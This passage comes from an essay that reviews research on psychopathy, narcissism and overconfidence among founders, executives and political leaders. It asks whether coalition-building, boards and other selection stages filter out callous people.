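Lee, Hwang and Chen come closest to studying the founders of the largest technology companies, but their sample covers large companies in general, and they measured overconfidence rather than dark traits. Popular accounts often use famous examples in place of such research. Macquarie University's *Why some of the most successful startup founders are ‘a bit toxic’* (2026) says that highly driven founders often show traits associated with the dark triad. It uses two well-known technology leaders as illustrations but gives no measurements of their traits. The research behind the article examined how pressure and difficult leadership affect employees' innovation, and found that such leaders can reduce it overall.

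Results for ordinary founders may not hold for founders of giant companies, because the effect of a trait may depend on how extreme the success is. Suppose a third of all founders are overconfident, and that they fail more often than others but are twice as likely to build a giant company, because they refuse early offers to buy the company and keep risking everything on growth. They would then make up half of the founders of giant companies, even though a study of ordinary businesses would mostly show them failing.

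Psychopathy could instead make founders less likely to keep a team together as the company grows. If highly psychopathic founders were half as likely as others to do so at each of three stages, they would be only an eighth as likely to get through all three. But driving people away might do little harm to a founder who could always replace them. Brownell's study of 52 teams can't show which is more realistic for a company with thousands of applicants for every job.

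Following founders from the start would be the best way to find out, but giant companies are so rare that even a study of 10,000 new founders might not include anyone who builds one. Researchers can find enough people to study by starting with the founders of existing giant companies, but they have to judge most of them from a distance, after success has shaped both how the founders behave and what other people say about them.

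## Political leaders compared with executives

Political leaders rarely take personality tests, so researchers usually have to judge them from a distance too. US presidents are the easiest to judge, because historians have spent years reading their letters and writing their biographies.

### Experts' ratings of US presidents

The psychologists Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer recruited 121 biographers, journalists and scholars to rate presidents they had studied. They had the experts complete a 596-item questionnaire on each president's character in the five years before he took office. Some experts rated more than one president, so there were 177 ratings in all, about four per president.

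Most of the questions concerned ordinary personality. Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012), in *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, used formulas from earlier research to turn the answers into estimates of psychopathic traits for the 42 presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush. Watts, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism*, estimated narcissism from the same ratings, so the two studies are not independent of each other. Both compared the presidents with published norms for the public:

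| Estimated trait | Presidents' average above the public's, in standard deviations | Average correlation between two experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Features of narcissistic personality disorder | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Grandiose narcissism | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Callous and manipulative core of psychopathy | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Fearless dominance (boldness) | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Impulsive and antisocial lifestyle | 0.13 | 0.42 |
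| Impulsive antisociality | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Vulnerable narcissism | 0.01 | 0.33 |

If presidents' scores vary about as much as other people's, the average president is more grandiose than about 78% of the public and bolder than about 66%. Presidents are hardly more impulsive than the average person.

The gap was larger for the callous and manipulative core, which covers traits such as guiltlessness and glibness, than for boldness, which Lilienfeld and colleagues emphasise. It is also the least certain of the high results, because experts on the same president often disagreed about it. Boldness and self-importance are easier to see in public than a lack of conscience. The formula also gives points for low anxiety, which is not the same as callousness.

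The norms may exaggerate the gap because they came from a version of the questionnaire designed for relatives, friends and acquaintances, who may rate people more kindly than biographers do. But the biographers did not rate the presidents higher on impulsiveness, as they probably would have if they were simply harsher judges.

The gap in grandiose narcissism is about four times as large as the gap between the German managing directors and the online participants in the Mannheim experiment. This does not show that presidents are more narcissistic than executives, because only the directors described themselves.

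US presidents who scored higher on fearless dominance, or boldness, did slightly better in historians' polls. The trait accounted for 3.6% of the differences in ratings of overall performance in one poll, and 6.4% of those in public persuasiveness. Impulsive antisociality was largely unrelated to rated performance, but presidents who scored higher on it were more likely to face impeachment resolutions in Congress and to tolerate unethical behaviour in subordinates.

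Presidents with more grandiose narcissism were better at setting an agenda and more likely to win the popular vote, but they also faced more impeachment resolutions and behaved less ethically. Almost all the links between narcissism and good results disappeared when Watts and colleagues controlled for extraversion. When they controlled for agreeableness, the links with bad results disappeared instead. The benefits seem to come from extraversion rather than from narcissism itself, as they do for the candidates for leadership in Grijalva's research.

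Grandiose narcissism also rose over time among the presidents, but not after the researchers controlled for extraversion. Television may have made it harder for a reserved person to win. Experts may also recognise narcissism more easily in recent presidents, although they did not report more of every kind of abnormal personality in them.

### How far hindsight affects the ratings

The experts tried to describe each president as he was before taking office, but they knew what he did afterwards. Historians' opinions of presidents depend on how their presidencies ended. Dean Simonton, a psychologist who studies presidential reputations, found that assassination raises a president's greatness rating about as much as five years in office does.

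Experts' ratings placed Theodore Roosevelt first for fearless dominance and William Howard Taft last. Roosevelt was famous for his energy, and Taft told his wife that politics made him sick. The ranking is therefore plausible, but experts who only repeated the two men's reputations would have produced it too.

Lilienfeld and colleagues argue that hindsight cannot fully explain their results, since the experts did not know that anyone would use their answers to estimate psychopathy. The results also held when the researchers left out eight historians who had rated both personality and performance, and two polls of British scholars gave broadly similar results. These checks address the concern that the same people supplied both sets of ratings, but hindsight could still have influenced the British scholars, who also knew how each presidency turned out.

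Watts and colleagues have a better argument. They point out that narcissism was associated with both success and misconduct, whereas an expert who simply admired a president would have rated him well on everything. More specific kinds of hindsight could still affect the ratings. Impeachment resolutions are public record, but a biographer who knows that Congress tried to remove a president may remember him as having always been reckless.

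### Candidates around the world

Alex Nai, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, has collected ratings of candidates in many countries. In the weeks after a national election, his team emails scholars of that country's politics and asks them to rate the main candidates. Unlike the research on presidents, these surveys include candidates who lost.

In *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, Nai and Toros (2020) analysed ratings of 157 candidates in 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019. More than 1,800 experts took part, an average of 6.3 per candidate. About a fifth of those invited replied. The experts rated each dark trait using only two statements, such as that the candidate "tends to be callous or insensitive", on a scale from 0 to 4.

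Narcissism had the highest average rating of the eight traits in the survey. The experts did not rate any voters, so the survey does not show whether candidates are more narcissistic than voters.

Nai and Toros then picked out 14 right-wing leaders whom political observers and the media often describe as autocratic. All of them had gained power through elections. Their average scores were:

| Trait (0 to 4) | 14 autocratic leaders | 59 other right-wing candidates | All 143 other candidates |
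|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.55 | 2.15 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.99 | 2.77 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.45 | 2.18 |

The paper reports that the autocrats differed from all other candidates in psychopathy by 0.67 standard deviations, but the formula it uses is meant for two groups of equal size. The usual formula for unequal groups gives about 1.2. The same correction raises the difference between the autocrats and the other right-wing candidates from the published 0.60 to about 0.75. These differences are large, but the estimates are imprecise because there were only 14 autocrats.

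More seriously, the experts' own politics may have influenced their ratings. On average they placed themselves slightly to the left, at 4.39 on a ten-point scale. The published averages imply that the 84 non-autocratic candidates of the left and centre scored about 1.87 for psychopathy, compared with 2.55 for those of the right. That 0.68-point gap is larger than the 0.50-point gap between the autocrats and the rest of the right. Right-wing candidates may really have been more callous, or left-leaning scholars may see callousness in policies they dislike. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Nai and Toros say that the extent of such bias "should not be overestimated".

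Comparing autocrats only with other right-wing candidates reduces this problem, but the same behavior can still affect both who is classified as an autocrat and how experts rate his personality. A leader who threatens judges and journalists will get a reputation as an autocrat, and the same threats will lead experts to call him callous. Nai and Toros point out that they did not ask the experts who was an autocrat, but the experts had probably seen the same news coverage as everyone else. Undergraduates gave similar ratings to some of the candidates, as one would expect if both groups relied on public reputation.

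Nai also found that candidates tended to win more votes if experts rated them higher on psychopathy or conscientiousness. The experts gave their ratings after the election, so knowing the results may have led them to see the winners as more ruthless and better organised.

### How politicians describe themselves

A few researchers have persuaded politicians to answer questionnaires. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* cites several of these studies, and their results are more favorable to politicians than the experts' assessments. Gijs Schumacher and Ingo Zettler found that Danish politicians scored higher than voters on Honesty-Humility. Some psychologists regard low levels of this trait as the core of dark personality. Asbjørn Sonne Nørgaard and Robert Klemmensen found that Danish members of parliament were more extraverted, conscientious and open than the average voter. Belgian members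 of parliament also described themselves as very conscientious.

The Danish result is not easy to dismiss, even though politicians have an obvious reason to describe themselves as honest and practice at doing so. People tend to exaggerate their narcissism when they answer as job applicants, and politicians who did the same would have looked less humble. The result may still be specific to Denmark, or modest politicians may have been more likely to take part.

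The Belgian research also found that less agreeable politicians tended to be more successful. If that is true elsewhere, a survey of ordinary members of parliament would underestimate how common disagreeable people are among party leaders and ministers.

### When politicians and chief executives took the same tests

Sweden has nearly ideal data, except that it does not cover dark traits. Military service was compulsory for men, so the armed forces examined nearly every Swedish man at about 18. Each man took an intelligence test, and a psychologist assessed his personality. Those who did well enough on the test also received a leadership score from 1 to 9, based partly on whether they would help a group hold together.

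Decades later, some of these men were running towns or companies. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked the test results to records of Swedish municipal politicians and national legislators. They reported in an earlier draft that politicians had, on average, been more intelligent and better suited to leadership than the rest of the population. Politicians from poorer backgrounds were also unusually able, so choosing able politicians did not mean choosing mainly from privileged families.

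Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, did the same for nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies. They combined intelligence, height and "noncognitive ability", which came from the personality assessment. The median chief executive of a large company had been in the top 5% of the population on this combined measure. Chief executives differed most from people in other highly skilled professions in noncognitive ability.

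So both routes seem to select people who were already able at 18. But these results don't show which route selects better people, because most of the politicians served in local government, while the top 5% figure applies to the heads of large companies. A fair comparison would match jobs of similar size, such as the mayor of a small town and the head of a company with 50 employees.

The tests also leave much unexplained about who becomes an executive. If 50,000 men are born in a year, 2,500 of them will score in the top 5%, and very few of those will run a large company. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits are apparently necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient. Luck, family connections or ruthlessness could decide who gets there, but the conscription records cannot show which.

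A high leadership score is not evidence of good character. A psychologist looking for young men to hold a platoon together would probably have marked down the openly hostile ones, but might have given a very high score to a charming, fearless 18-year-old who cared little about other people.

The Swedish data have a great advantage over the ratings of presidents and candidates because the men took the tests before any of them had power. Neither hindsight nor the experience of power could have affected their scores. However, the armed forces did not measure callousness, so researchers cannot use the data to compare politicians directly with chief executives on that trait. To do that, they would have to test a new generation and wait about thirty years.

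### Who wants to lead

Researchers can also study people before they have power by asking what work they would like. Du and colleagues (2026) gave 609 undergraduates questionnaires on seven parts of the dark triad. Two weeks later, the students rated their interest in different kinds of work, including "influence", which means leading and persuading others in business, politics and law.

The researchers used network analysis, which estimates the link between each pair of measures after allowing for all the others. Interest in influence had the strongest overall links with the dark traits. In this sample, students with dark traits were more likely to be interested in leading than in areas such as nature or health care.

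According to Holistic News' *The Dark Side of Leadership Is No Accident*, narcissism and a cynical view of people were associated with interest in influence. Among the components of psychopathy, boldness was associated with interest in health careers, and meanness with interest in technology and mechanical work. The result for boldness is surprising, since bold people report having held more leadership positions. One possible explanation is that bold students often also want admiration, and boldness may predict little more once the analysis controls for that desire.

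This evidence is about self-selection, not who gets promoted or elected. It also can't show whether dark traits draw people more towards business or politics, because the questionnaire measures the two as one interest.

A larger study found a less consistent pattern. The University of Copenhagen's *Dark personality levels relate to people's job interests and chosen careers* (2026) describes research on more than 8,000 people in Germany, the United States and Denmark. People who scored higher on D, the common core of dark traits, were less interested in social jobs such as nursing and teaching, and less likely to hold them. In Germany they were more interested in jobs such as manager or salesperson, but this was not generally true in the other two countries. The Danish data included people's actual jobs, so they are a better guide to careers than students' preferences are.

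People with dark traits may therefore avoid caring work more reliably than they seek leadership. That alone could slightly raise the proportion of callous people in business and politics, because those who avoid caring work take jobs in other fields.

### The four groups side by side

None of the studies of politicians described here measured overconfidence. Researchers could measure it by asking candidates to forecast their share of the vote and comparing the forecasts with the results, as others have done with chief financial officers' forecasts of the stock market.

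The table gives the most useful evidence for each group, how researchers obtained it, and which other groups in the same row it can be compared with. "Roughly" means the measure was the same or similar but the samples or raters differed. No entry for politicians can be compared with the one for executives or founders, so the evidence cannot show whether dark traits are more common among political leaders or business leaders.

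| | General population | Executives | Founders | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychopathy** | 0.2% above a high cut-off. Clinical screening scale. Roughly comparable with executives. | 3% of 203 managers and other staff above the same cut-off. One consultant's ratings. Roughly comparable with the public. | No reliable rate. Questionnaires. Not comparable. | US presidents 0.74 standard deviations above the public on the callous core. Experts' ratings. Roughly comparable with the public only. |
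| **Narcissism** | Average of 12.1 out of 37 among 601 online participants. Self-report. Roughly comparable with executives. | Average of 13.6 among 97 German managing directors. Self-report. Roughly comparable with the public. | Almost no difference from employees in two Dutch samples. Self-report. Comparable with those employees only. | US presidents 0.78 standard deviations above the public on the grandiose kind. Experts' ratings. Roughly comparable with the public only. |
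| **Overconfidence** | People, mostly students, give ranges that are much too narrow. Answers checked against facts. Roughly comparable with executives. | Finance chiefs' 80% ranges contained the market return 36% of the time. Forecasts checked against results. Roughly comparable with the public. | Founders running large companies more overconfident than hired chief executives. Profit forecasts, stock options and language. Comparable with those executives only. | Not measured in these studies. |

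## Whether coalition-building filters out dark traits

How people reach the top may help show whether politics or business does more to keep callous people out, since the traits of those already there can't show this. A politician has to win and keep the support of many people, and some of them may refuse to back someone who treats others badly.

### Five questions about any filter

A filter is any stage at which other people can refuse to let someone gain or keep power. Whether it stops people with dark traits depends on the answers to five questions:

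- **Who can refuse?** It may be one boss, a few hundred members of parliament or millions of voters.
- **What do they know about the person?** Some have worked with the candidate for ten years, while others have seen a few speeches.
- **What do they select for?** They may want an honest leader, but they may care more about winning or about loyalty to their own group.
- **How often can they refuse again?** A party that can replace its leader at any time has more chances to correct a mistake than one that chooses a leader for life.
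- **What does refusing cost them?** A secret ballot protects a voter, but a minister who opposes the leader may lose a job, or under a dictator, be killed.

Mukunda, in *Picking Presidents*, calls leaders "filtered" if an organisation has watched them closely for years before choosing them. Long scrutiny removes unusual candidates, so filtered leaders tend to be competent but unexceptional, while unfiltered leaders are more often excellent or terrible. Theodore Roosevelt and Andrew Johnson both became US president after their predecessors were assassinated, and Mukunda ranks Roosevelt among the best presidents and Johnson among the worst. A filter strict enough to stop Johnson might also have stopped Roosevelt, since party leaders had made Roosevelt vice president to get him out of the way.

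Long scrutiny of candidates also fails if the people judging them want the wrong thing. Mukunda describes James Buchanan, president just before the Civil War, as one of the most experienced politicians ever elected president and the president most historians rank as the worst. The Democratic nomination then required two-thirds of the delegates, so nobody could win it without Southern support, and Southern leaders refused anyone who did not support slavery. Buchanan managed to build this difficult coalition, but when Southern states began to leave the Union, he declared that he had no power to stop them.

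### The argument for coalition-building

The case for coalition-building as a filter against dark traits has four premises:

1. A politician needs many supporters to gain power.
2. Supporters learn how the politician treats other people.
3. Supporters prefer not to be exploited.
4. Supporters can leave.

If all four are true, callous politicians should lose supporters faster than others and drop out more often before reaching high office. This is a claim about rates, so a single callous prime minister would not refute it.

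The premise that politicians need many supporters is the easiest to accept, at least in a democracy, though some need far fewer than others. A candidate in a safe seat may only have to win over the local party, and a vice president can become president without winning another election.

### Whether treating people badly costs them power

The best long-term evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, followed two groups of 457 and 214 people who had taken personality tests as students at US universities. About 14 years later, the researchers measured each person's power at work, including rank and influence over decisions. In the smaller group, colleagues also rated the person's power and behaviour.

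The researchers were interested in disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, which overlaps with the dark traits.

Disagreeable students ended up with about as much power as everyone else. The standardised effect of disagreeableness was 0.05 in the larger group and 0.02 in the smaller one, and both could easily be due to chance. The effect of extraversion was about 0.25 in both groups. The result was similar for men and women, and in harsh and friendly workplaces.

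The behaviour ratings in the smaller group suggest why:

| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with disagreeableness 14 years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Helping and caring about others | 0.36 | -0.23 |
| Political behaviour, such as building alliances | 0.49 | -0.09 |
| Doing the job well | 0.45 | -0.11 |

Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but were also less helpful and caring, which was associated with having less. The estimated effects, +0.11 and -0.16, roughly cancelled out.

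This supports only part of the coalition argument. People who treated colleagues badly seem to have lost some power as a result, but they gained about as much by frightening people. If workplaces filtered out callous people, the disagreeable students should have ended up with less power than the others, but they didn't.

The result for political behaviour also counts against the argument that coalition-building filters out dark traits. Political behaviour, which includes building alliances with influential people, had the strongest link with power. Disagreeable people did almost as much of it as everyone else, and the small difference could be due to chance, so they may be able to build a coalition without being kind to the people in it.

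The study's results don't rule out a small effect in either direction. In the larger group, the 95% confidence interval for disagreeableness runs from -0.04 to 0.14, which is consistent with a weak advantage like the one Landay and her colleagues found for psychopathy. The participants were only about 38 on average, so few would have reached the top of a large organisation. Those in the smaller group chose which colleagues would rate them, so someone who bullied some colleagues could have picked raters they hadn't bullied.

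Being disagreeable may hurt people more in politics than it did in these workplaces. According to Medical Xpress (2020), Anderson cautioned that the findings do not directly apply to elections, but thought disagreeable politicians might have more trouble keeping the alliances they need.

### Influence in the US Congress

Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues studied 151 US senators in *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (2016). The Senate should be a favorable setting for coalition-building to filter out dark traits, because senators get to know each other over years and can refuse to support any bill a colleague proposes, usually at little risk to themselves.

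Scientific American's *Which Leads to Greater Political Power* describes a study in which trained coders watched the first minute of 502 speeches from 1989 to 1998, one for each senator in each two-year Congress. The coders looked for signs of virtue, such as remarks about compromise, and signs of vice, such as a lack of emotional expression. The researchers measured senators' influence by how well they persuaded colleagues to cosponsor their bills.

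Virtuous senators became more influential after they took on leadership roles. Senators who showed signs of vice did not, and those who showed signs of psychopathy sometimes became less influential. The coalition argument predicts this, because a leader depends on colleagues' cooperation more than an ordinary senator does.

But one minute of a formal speech is weak evidence of how a senator treats people. A skilled manipulator can look warm for a minute, and the coders would have counted that as virtue. All the senators had already won their seats, so the study cannot show whether callous candidates are less likely to reach the Senate. The result also may not apply to other kinds of power. In *Study shows virtues, not vices, lead to more effective political leadership* (2016), ten Brinke describes hedge funds as an arena "where virtue may not be the best strategy".

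*Entrepreneurs of conflict* (Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood, 2026) provides evidence on how both colleagues and voters respond to politicians who make personal attacks. The study used an AI language model to find such attacks in 2.2 million public statements by members of the Congress that sat from 2023 to early 2025. House members who attacked people more often had fewer seats on prestigious committees, though there was no such difference in the Senate. Members who made more attacks did no better or worse with voters, after adjusting for how safe their districts were, but they got much more attention. The 25 members of Congress who made the most attacks received more cable news coverage than the 75 who made the fewest received in total.

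Some members who insult opponents in public may be pleasant to work with and not exploit their allies. The election results were from 2022, before the members made the statements, so they show that politicians with this style had not done worse at the polls, but not how voters reacted to these insults. Party leaders, who deal with these members in person and have a say in committee seats, may mind the behaviour more than voters do.

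### What supporters know

Party leaders probably know more than voters about how a politician behaves in private, because a politician can work closely with a few hundred colleagues but not with ten million voters. The more supporters someone needs, the less a typical supporter will know about them. A very broad coalition may therefore be worse at detecting callousness than a small one whose members know the politician well.

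Dark traits can even help with people who see little of the candidate, because narcissists make a good first impression that takes time to wear off. Most voters never spend enough time with a candidate for that to happen, and the candidate's staff control much of what voters see.

People who know a politician well can warn everyone else, as former staff and rivals often do. But voters hear accusations about every serious candidate, so they may not be able to tell a true warning from an ordinary political attack.

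Even when many people suspect that a leader is malevolent, they may not act together to stop him. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that many people suspected Hitler, Stalin and Mao of being malevolent, but that this was not common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. For example, ten ministers might each privately think that the leader is dangerous, and any six of them could remove him. If each minister believes that only two others agree, nobody will want to speak first, although all ten would vote to remove him.

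Dictators also made it harder for people to share their suspicions. Many successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries, and anyone who accused them risked reprisals. Althaus and Baumann think that a cheat-proof test of dark traits might turn private doubts into common knowledge. No such test exists, and they acknowledge that a government could misuse one to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

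### What supporters want

People who don't want to be exploited may not mind if their leader exploits someone else. Voters who feel threatened by a rival group or a foreign country may want a ruthless leader, as long as they expect that leader to be ruthless toward the other side. They could know exactly how a politician treats opponents and vote for that person because of it.

In four studies with 1,209 participants in total, Mercadante and colleagues (2026) distinguished dominance-oriented managers, who put their own advancement ahead of shared goals, from prestige-oriented managers, who care about both. Dominance-oriented managers rated subordinates with dark traits more favourably, partly because they cared more about their own goals.

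UBC News' *Why ruthless characters rise at work and why some managers choose them* (2026) describes the two main studies. In one, managers assessed fictional job candidates with the same qualifications who handled workplace situations differently. Managers who put their own careers first gave higher ratings to the manipulative or self-interested candidates. In the other, managers described their favourite and least favourite real employees, and those who prioritised personal gain were more likely to have favourites with dark traits.

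Karl Aquino, one of the researchers, suggests that people with dark personalities are useful for work that others avoid. Managers who want to lay off staff without looking cruel may be glad to have a subordinate who doesn't mind doing it. Aquino also warns that such employees "may well stab them in the back".

These studies show whom managers liked, but not whom they promoted. Using fictional candidates has the same weakness as using written descriptions, as Nevicka and Sedikides's research did. Canadian HR Reporter's *The ‘dark’ side of hiring* calls the managers who back such people a small but significant group, so most managers may prefer decent subordinates. But if dominance-oriented managers are more common in senior posts, ambitious people will meet more of them as they rise. Coalition-building could then favour dark traits near the top, where the consequences are greatest.

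Politicians have similar reasons to want ruthless allies. A party leader needs someone to discipline rebels, and a party that keeps losing elections may overlook many faults in a candidate who can win. Althaus and Baumann suggest that psychopathy and narcissism could benefit a party by helping with negotiations or winning public approval. That would fit Nai's tentative finding about psychopathy and votes.

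### When supporters can no longer leave

Hitler, Stalin and Mao all needed supporters on their way to power, and they are the most obvious counterexamples to the coalition argument.

Stalin's allies had an unusually clear warning about him. In early 1923, Lenin wrote that Stalin was too rude and suggested removing him as general secretary of the Communist Party. Party leaders heard the letter in 1924 and kept him anyway. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev defended him because he was their ally against Leon Trotsky. Stalin later joined Nikolai Bukharin to defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev, then turned on Bukharin. He had all three former allies executed between 1936 and 1938.

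In 1924, Stalin's colleagues knew something about how he treated people and could still refuse him. They seem to have thought that he would mistreat other people rather than them. By the time he targeted them, they could be killed for opposing him.

Hitler and Mao also made it much harder for people to refuse them. The Nazi Party's best result in a free election was 37% of the vote, in July 1932. Conservative politicians helped make Hitler chancellor in January 1933 because they thought they could control him. Less than two months later, parliament gave his government the power to make laws without parliamentary consent. In China, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in 1959, during the famine it caused. Mao had him dismissed, which showed other officials that they could be punished for criticism.

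These cases disprove the claim that anyone who can build a large coalition must be decent. They don't show how often coalition-building fails to filter out callous politicians, because people remember the dictators who succeeded, and nobody has a list of those whose colleagues stopped them while they were still running a local party branch.

Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge that historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability or extremist ideology may matter more than a leader's personality. They include Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose through the same party as Stalin, among the autocratic leaders who seemed more benevolent.

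### How much the direction of a filter matters

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it is not enough to know that a leader has passed many tests. Imagine 100,000 candidates, of whom 5% are high in dark traits. At each of three stages, one in ten of the other candidates gets through. The candidates with dark traits might pass half as often as the others, equally often or 1.5 times as often:

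| Stage | Other candidates left | Dark candidates left if they pass half as often | If they pass equally often | If they pass 1.5 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 5,000 (5%) | 5,000 (5%) |
| After one | 9,500 | 250 (2.6%) | 500 (5%) | 750 (7.3%) |
| After two | 950 | 13 (1.3%) | 50 (5%) | 113 (10.6%) |
| After three | 95 | 0.6 (0.7%) | 5 (5%) | 17 (15%) |

Reaching the top is very hard in all three cases, but the final share of people with dark traits ranges from 0.7% to 15%. Adding stages lowers that share only if candidates with dark traits pass less often than others. After six stages, the share would be less than 0.1% if they passed half as often, but about 37% if they passed 1.5 times as often. Anderson's results are closest to the case in which everyone passes equally often.

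One stage that filters out candidates with dark traits can largely offset others that favor them. If these candidates started as 5% of the pool, then passed two stages 1.5 times as often as other candidates and a third stage half as often, they would make up 5.6% of those left.

The 0.7% figure is probably too low, even if every stage filters out dark candidates more often than others. It assumes that each stage is just as good at catching the dark candidates who passed the earlier ones, and they may have passed because they hide their traits well. If half of the dark candidates hid their traits perfectly and the other half always failed to, the share would fall to 2.6% after one stage and stay there through any number of similar stages, because every dark candidate left would be able to pass them.

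The direction may also differ between traits. Baktash and Jirjahn (2026), in *Up to the Top or Stuck in the Middle*, analysed a German survey in which university-educated employees rated themselves on a few statements about each dark trait. Self-employed people were not part of the analysis, so it does not cover founders. The results for men show how the chance of reaching each level changed with one more point on a five-point scale:

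| Trait | Being a middle manager rather than a non-manager | Being a top manager rather than a middle manager |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 3.1 percentage points higher | 9.2 points higher |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 points higher | 18 points lower |

Among women, Machiavellianism was linked to being a middle manager but not to being a top manager.

The results for top managers are fragile, because the 134 observations of male managers include only 14 of top managers, and the survey may have counted the same man in more than one year. If the pattern is real, companies tend to stop openly callous men before they reach the top but let manipulative ones through. A political coalition might well do the same, because Machiavellian tactics include flattery and alliance-building. In that case, it would mostly filter out people who can't hide their contempt for others.

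### Removing bad characters and restraining them

Supporters can protect themselves from a callous politician by keeping that person out of office, or by blocking harmful decisions once the person is in office. Keeping callous people out requires judging character, which is difficult, whereas blocking harmful decisions only requires judging the decisions and being able to stop the bad ones.

The Senate study is mainly evidence that the need for allies restrains senators who show signs of psychopathy. These senators got less help from their colleagues in passing laws, which can limit the harm they do, but the study did not show that they were more likely to lose their seats.

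Restraining leaders also protects against those who are kind but overconfident and would pass a test of character. Anderson and colleagues suggest that nasty behaviour among powerful people may result from having power, in which case even a perfect test at the start of a career would miss it.

But other people can restrain a leader only while they can still refuse to cooperate. The conservatives who helped Hitler into office relied on their ability to restrain him, which they would not have needed if they had kept him out, and they lost most of it within months.

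Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a leader behaves well because of good character or because other people restrain them. A prime minister who has governed decently for ten years may be a decent person, or may have had colleagues who would have rebelled at anything worse. That record is good evidence of how the prime minister will behave while colleagues can still rebel, but much weaker evidence of how the prime minister would behave if nobody could.

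## What tests business leaders pass

Few business leaders have to win a vote among the people who work for them, but all of them need things that other people can withhold. Each group that can refuse a leader is a possible filter, so the five questions about political filters apply to business too. The answers vary between companies, but they are usually something like this:

| Who can refuse | What they know about how the leader treats people | What they mainly want | When they can refuse | What refusing costs them |
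|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders | A great deal | A successful company and a fair share of it | Any day | Their job, and often some of their shares |
| Early employees | A great deal | Pay, shares and bearable work | Any day | Their job, and often some of their shares |
| Investors in private companies | Something, from meetings and references | A very large return | When the company needs money, or through the board | A rival may get the deal |
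| Boards | What they see in meetings | Good results | Any meeting, if they have the votes | Conflict, and perhaps their seats |
| Shareholders | Mostly what the company publishes | A higher share price | At yearly votes, or by selling | Little, if they sell |
| Customers | Almost nothing | A good product at a good price | At each purchase | Little, if there is an alternative |
| Lenders | Mainly the accounts | Repayment | When the company needs a new loan or breaks the terms of an old one | Lost interest |
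| Regulators | Complaints and records | Obedience to the law | When the law gives them grounds | A long court case |

The people who know a leader's character best can often do nothing but leave, while those who can dismiss the leader usually know much less about it.

### How boards choose a chief executive

A hired chief executive needs a board's approval, but many boards choose someone they barely know. *Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2017) covers more than 2,600 assessments of candidates for senior posts, mostly at companies owned by private equity firms or funded by venture capital. Almost 60% of the candidates came from outside the hiring company. The average candidate had spent 4.9 years of a 23.5-year career with their current employer.

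The consulting firm ghSMART conducted the assessments and charged at least $20,000 for each one. An interviewer spent four hours going through the candidate's life from childhood on, asking for specific examples of what they had done in every job. The interviewer then wrote a report of 20 to 40 pages and graded the candidate on 30 characteristics.

Most of the characteristics concern ability and getting things done, but a few concern decency. *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen, 2012) reproduces the firm's guidelines. Candidates get a high grade for respect if their teams would call them fair, and a low one if they are self-absorbed. The grade for integrity depends on whether they cut ethical corners.

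Boards seem to prefer more considerate candidates. Kaplan and Sorensen found that hired candidates had more general ability than the others and better "interpersonal skills", which include respect, listening, teamwork and openness to criticism. *Have CEOs Changed?* (Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen, 2024) found the same among 1,299 candidates for chief executive, 645 of whom got the job.

This doesn't mean that chief executives are unusually considerate. The researchers' scale runs from interpersonal skills at one end to "execution" skills, such as speed and aggressiveness, at the other. Candidates for chief executive were closer to the execution end than candidates for other posts, and among those other candidates, the ones closer to the execution end were more likely to become chief executives later. Forceful people seem to advance further, and boards then choose the somewhat more considerate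 ones among them.

Chicago Booth's *What are the four characteristics that predict a CEO?* (2016) suggests that charm may sway boards too often. The grades for respect and openness to criticism give this little support, because those traits are not charm and the researchers measured charisma separately. In the larger dataset, hired chief executives were only 0.07 standard deviations more charismatic than candidates overall before 2009, and 0.02 more afterwards.

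A manipulative candidate might still seem respectful for four hours. The grades predict later careers, so they measure something real, but these studies did not test whether chief executives who got high grades for respect later treated people well.

Boards that look only at results have a reason to value consideration for others less. Kaplan and colleagues compared ghSMART's assessments of 316 candidates for chief executive with the companies' later performance. At companies bought out by private equity firms, success was associated with persistence, aggressiveness and holding people accountable. It was also associated with keeping commitments, so breaking promises was no advantage. At venture-funded companies, where the patterns were weaker, better teamwork was associated with worse performance.

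Kaplan and Sorensen conclude that boards give interpersonal skills too much weight. Giving those skills less weight may raise investors' returns, but it would also make treating people well less of an advantage at one of the few stages where it seems to help a candidate.

### How chief executives choose their boards

A board is less likely to dismiss a chief executive who picked its members. Zhu and Chen (2015), in *Narcissism, director selection, and risk-taking spending*, argue that chief executives favour new directors who are about as narcissistic as they are, or who have worked with similar chief executives. The match was closer when the chief executive had more power over the board, for example by also chairing it.

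Pressure to appoint more varied boards did not stop chief executives from seeking directors with personalities like their own. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *When CEO Narcissism Spreads to the Board*, powerful chief executives who took on directors of a different background looked even harder for this similarity. When the new directors were closer to the chief executive in narcissism, the company spent more on acquisitions, research and other risky investments.

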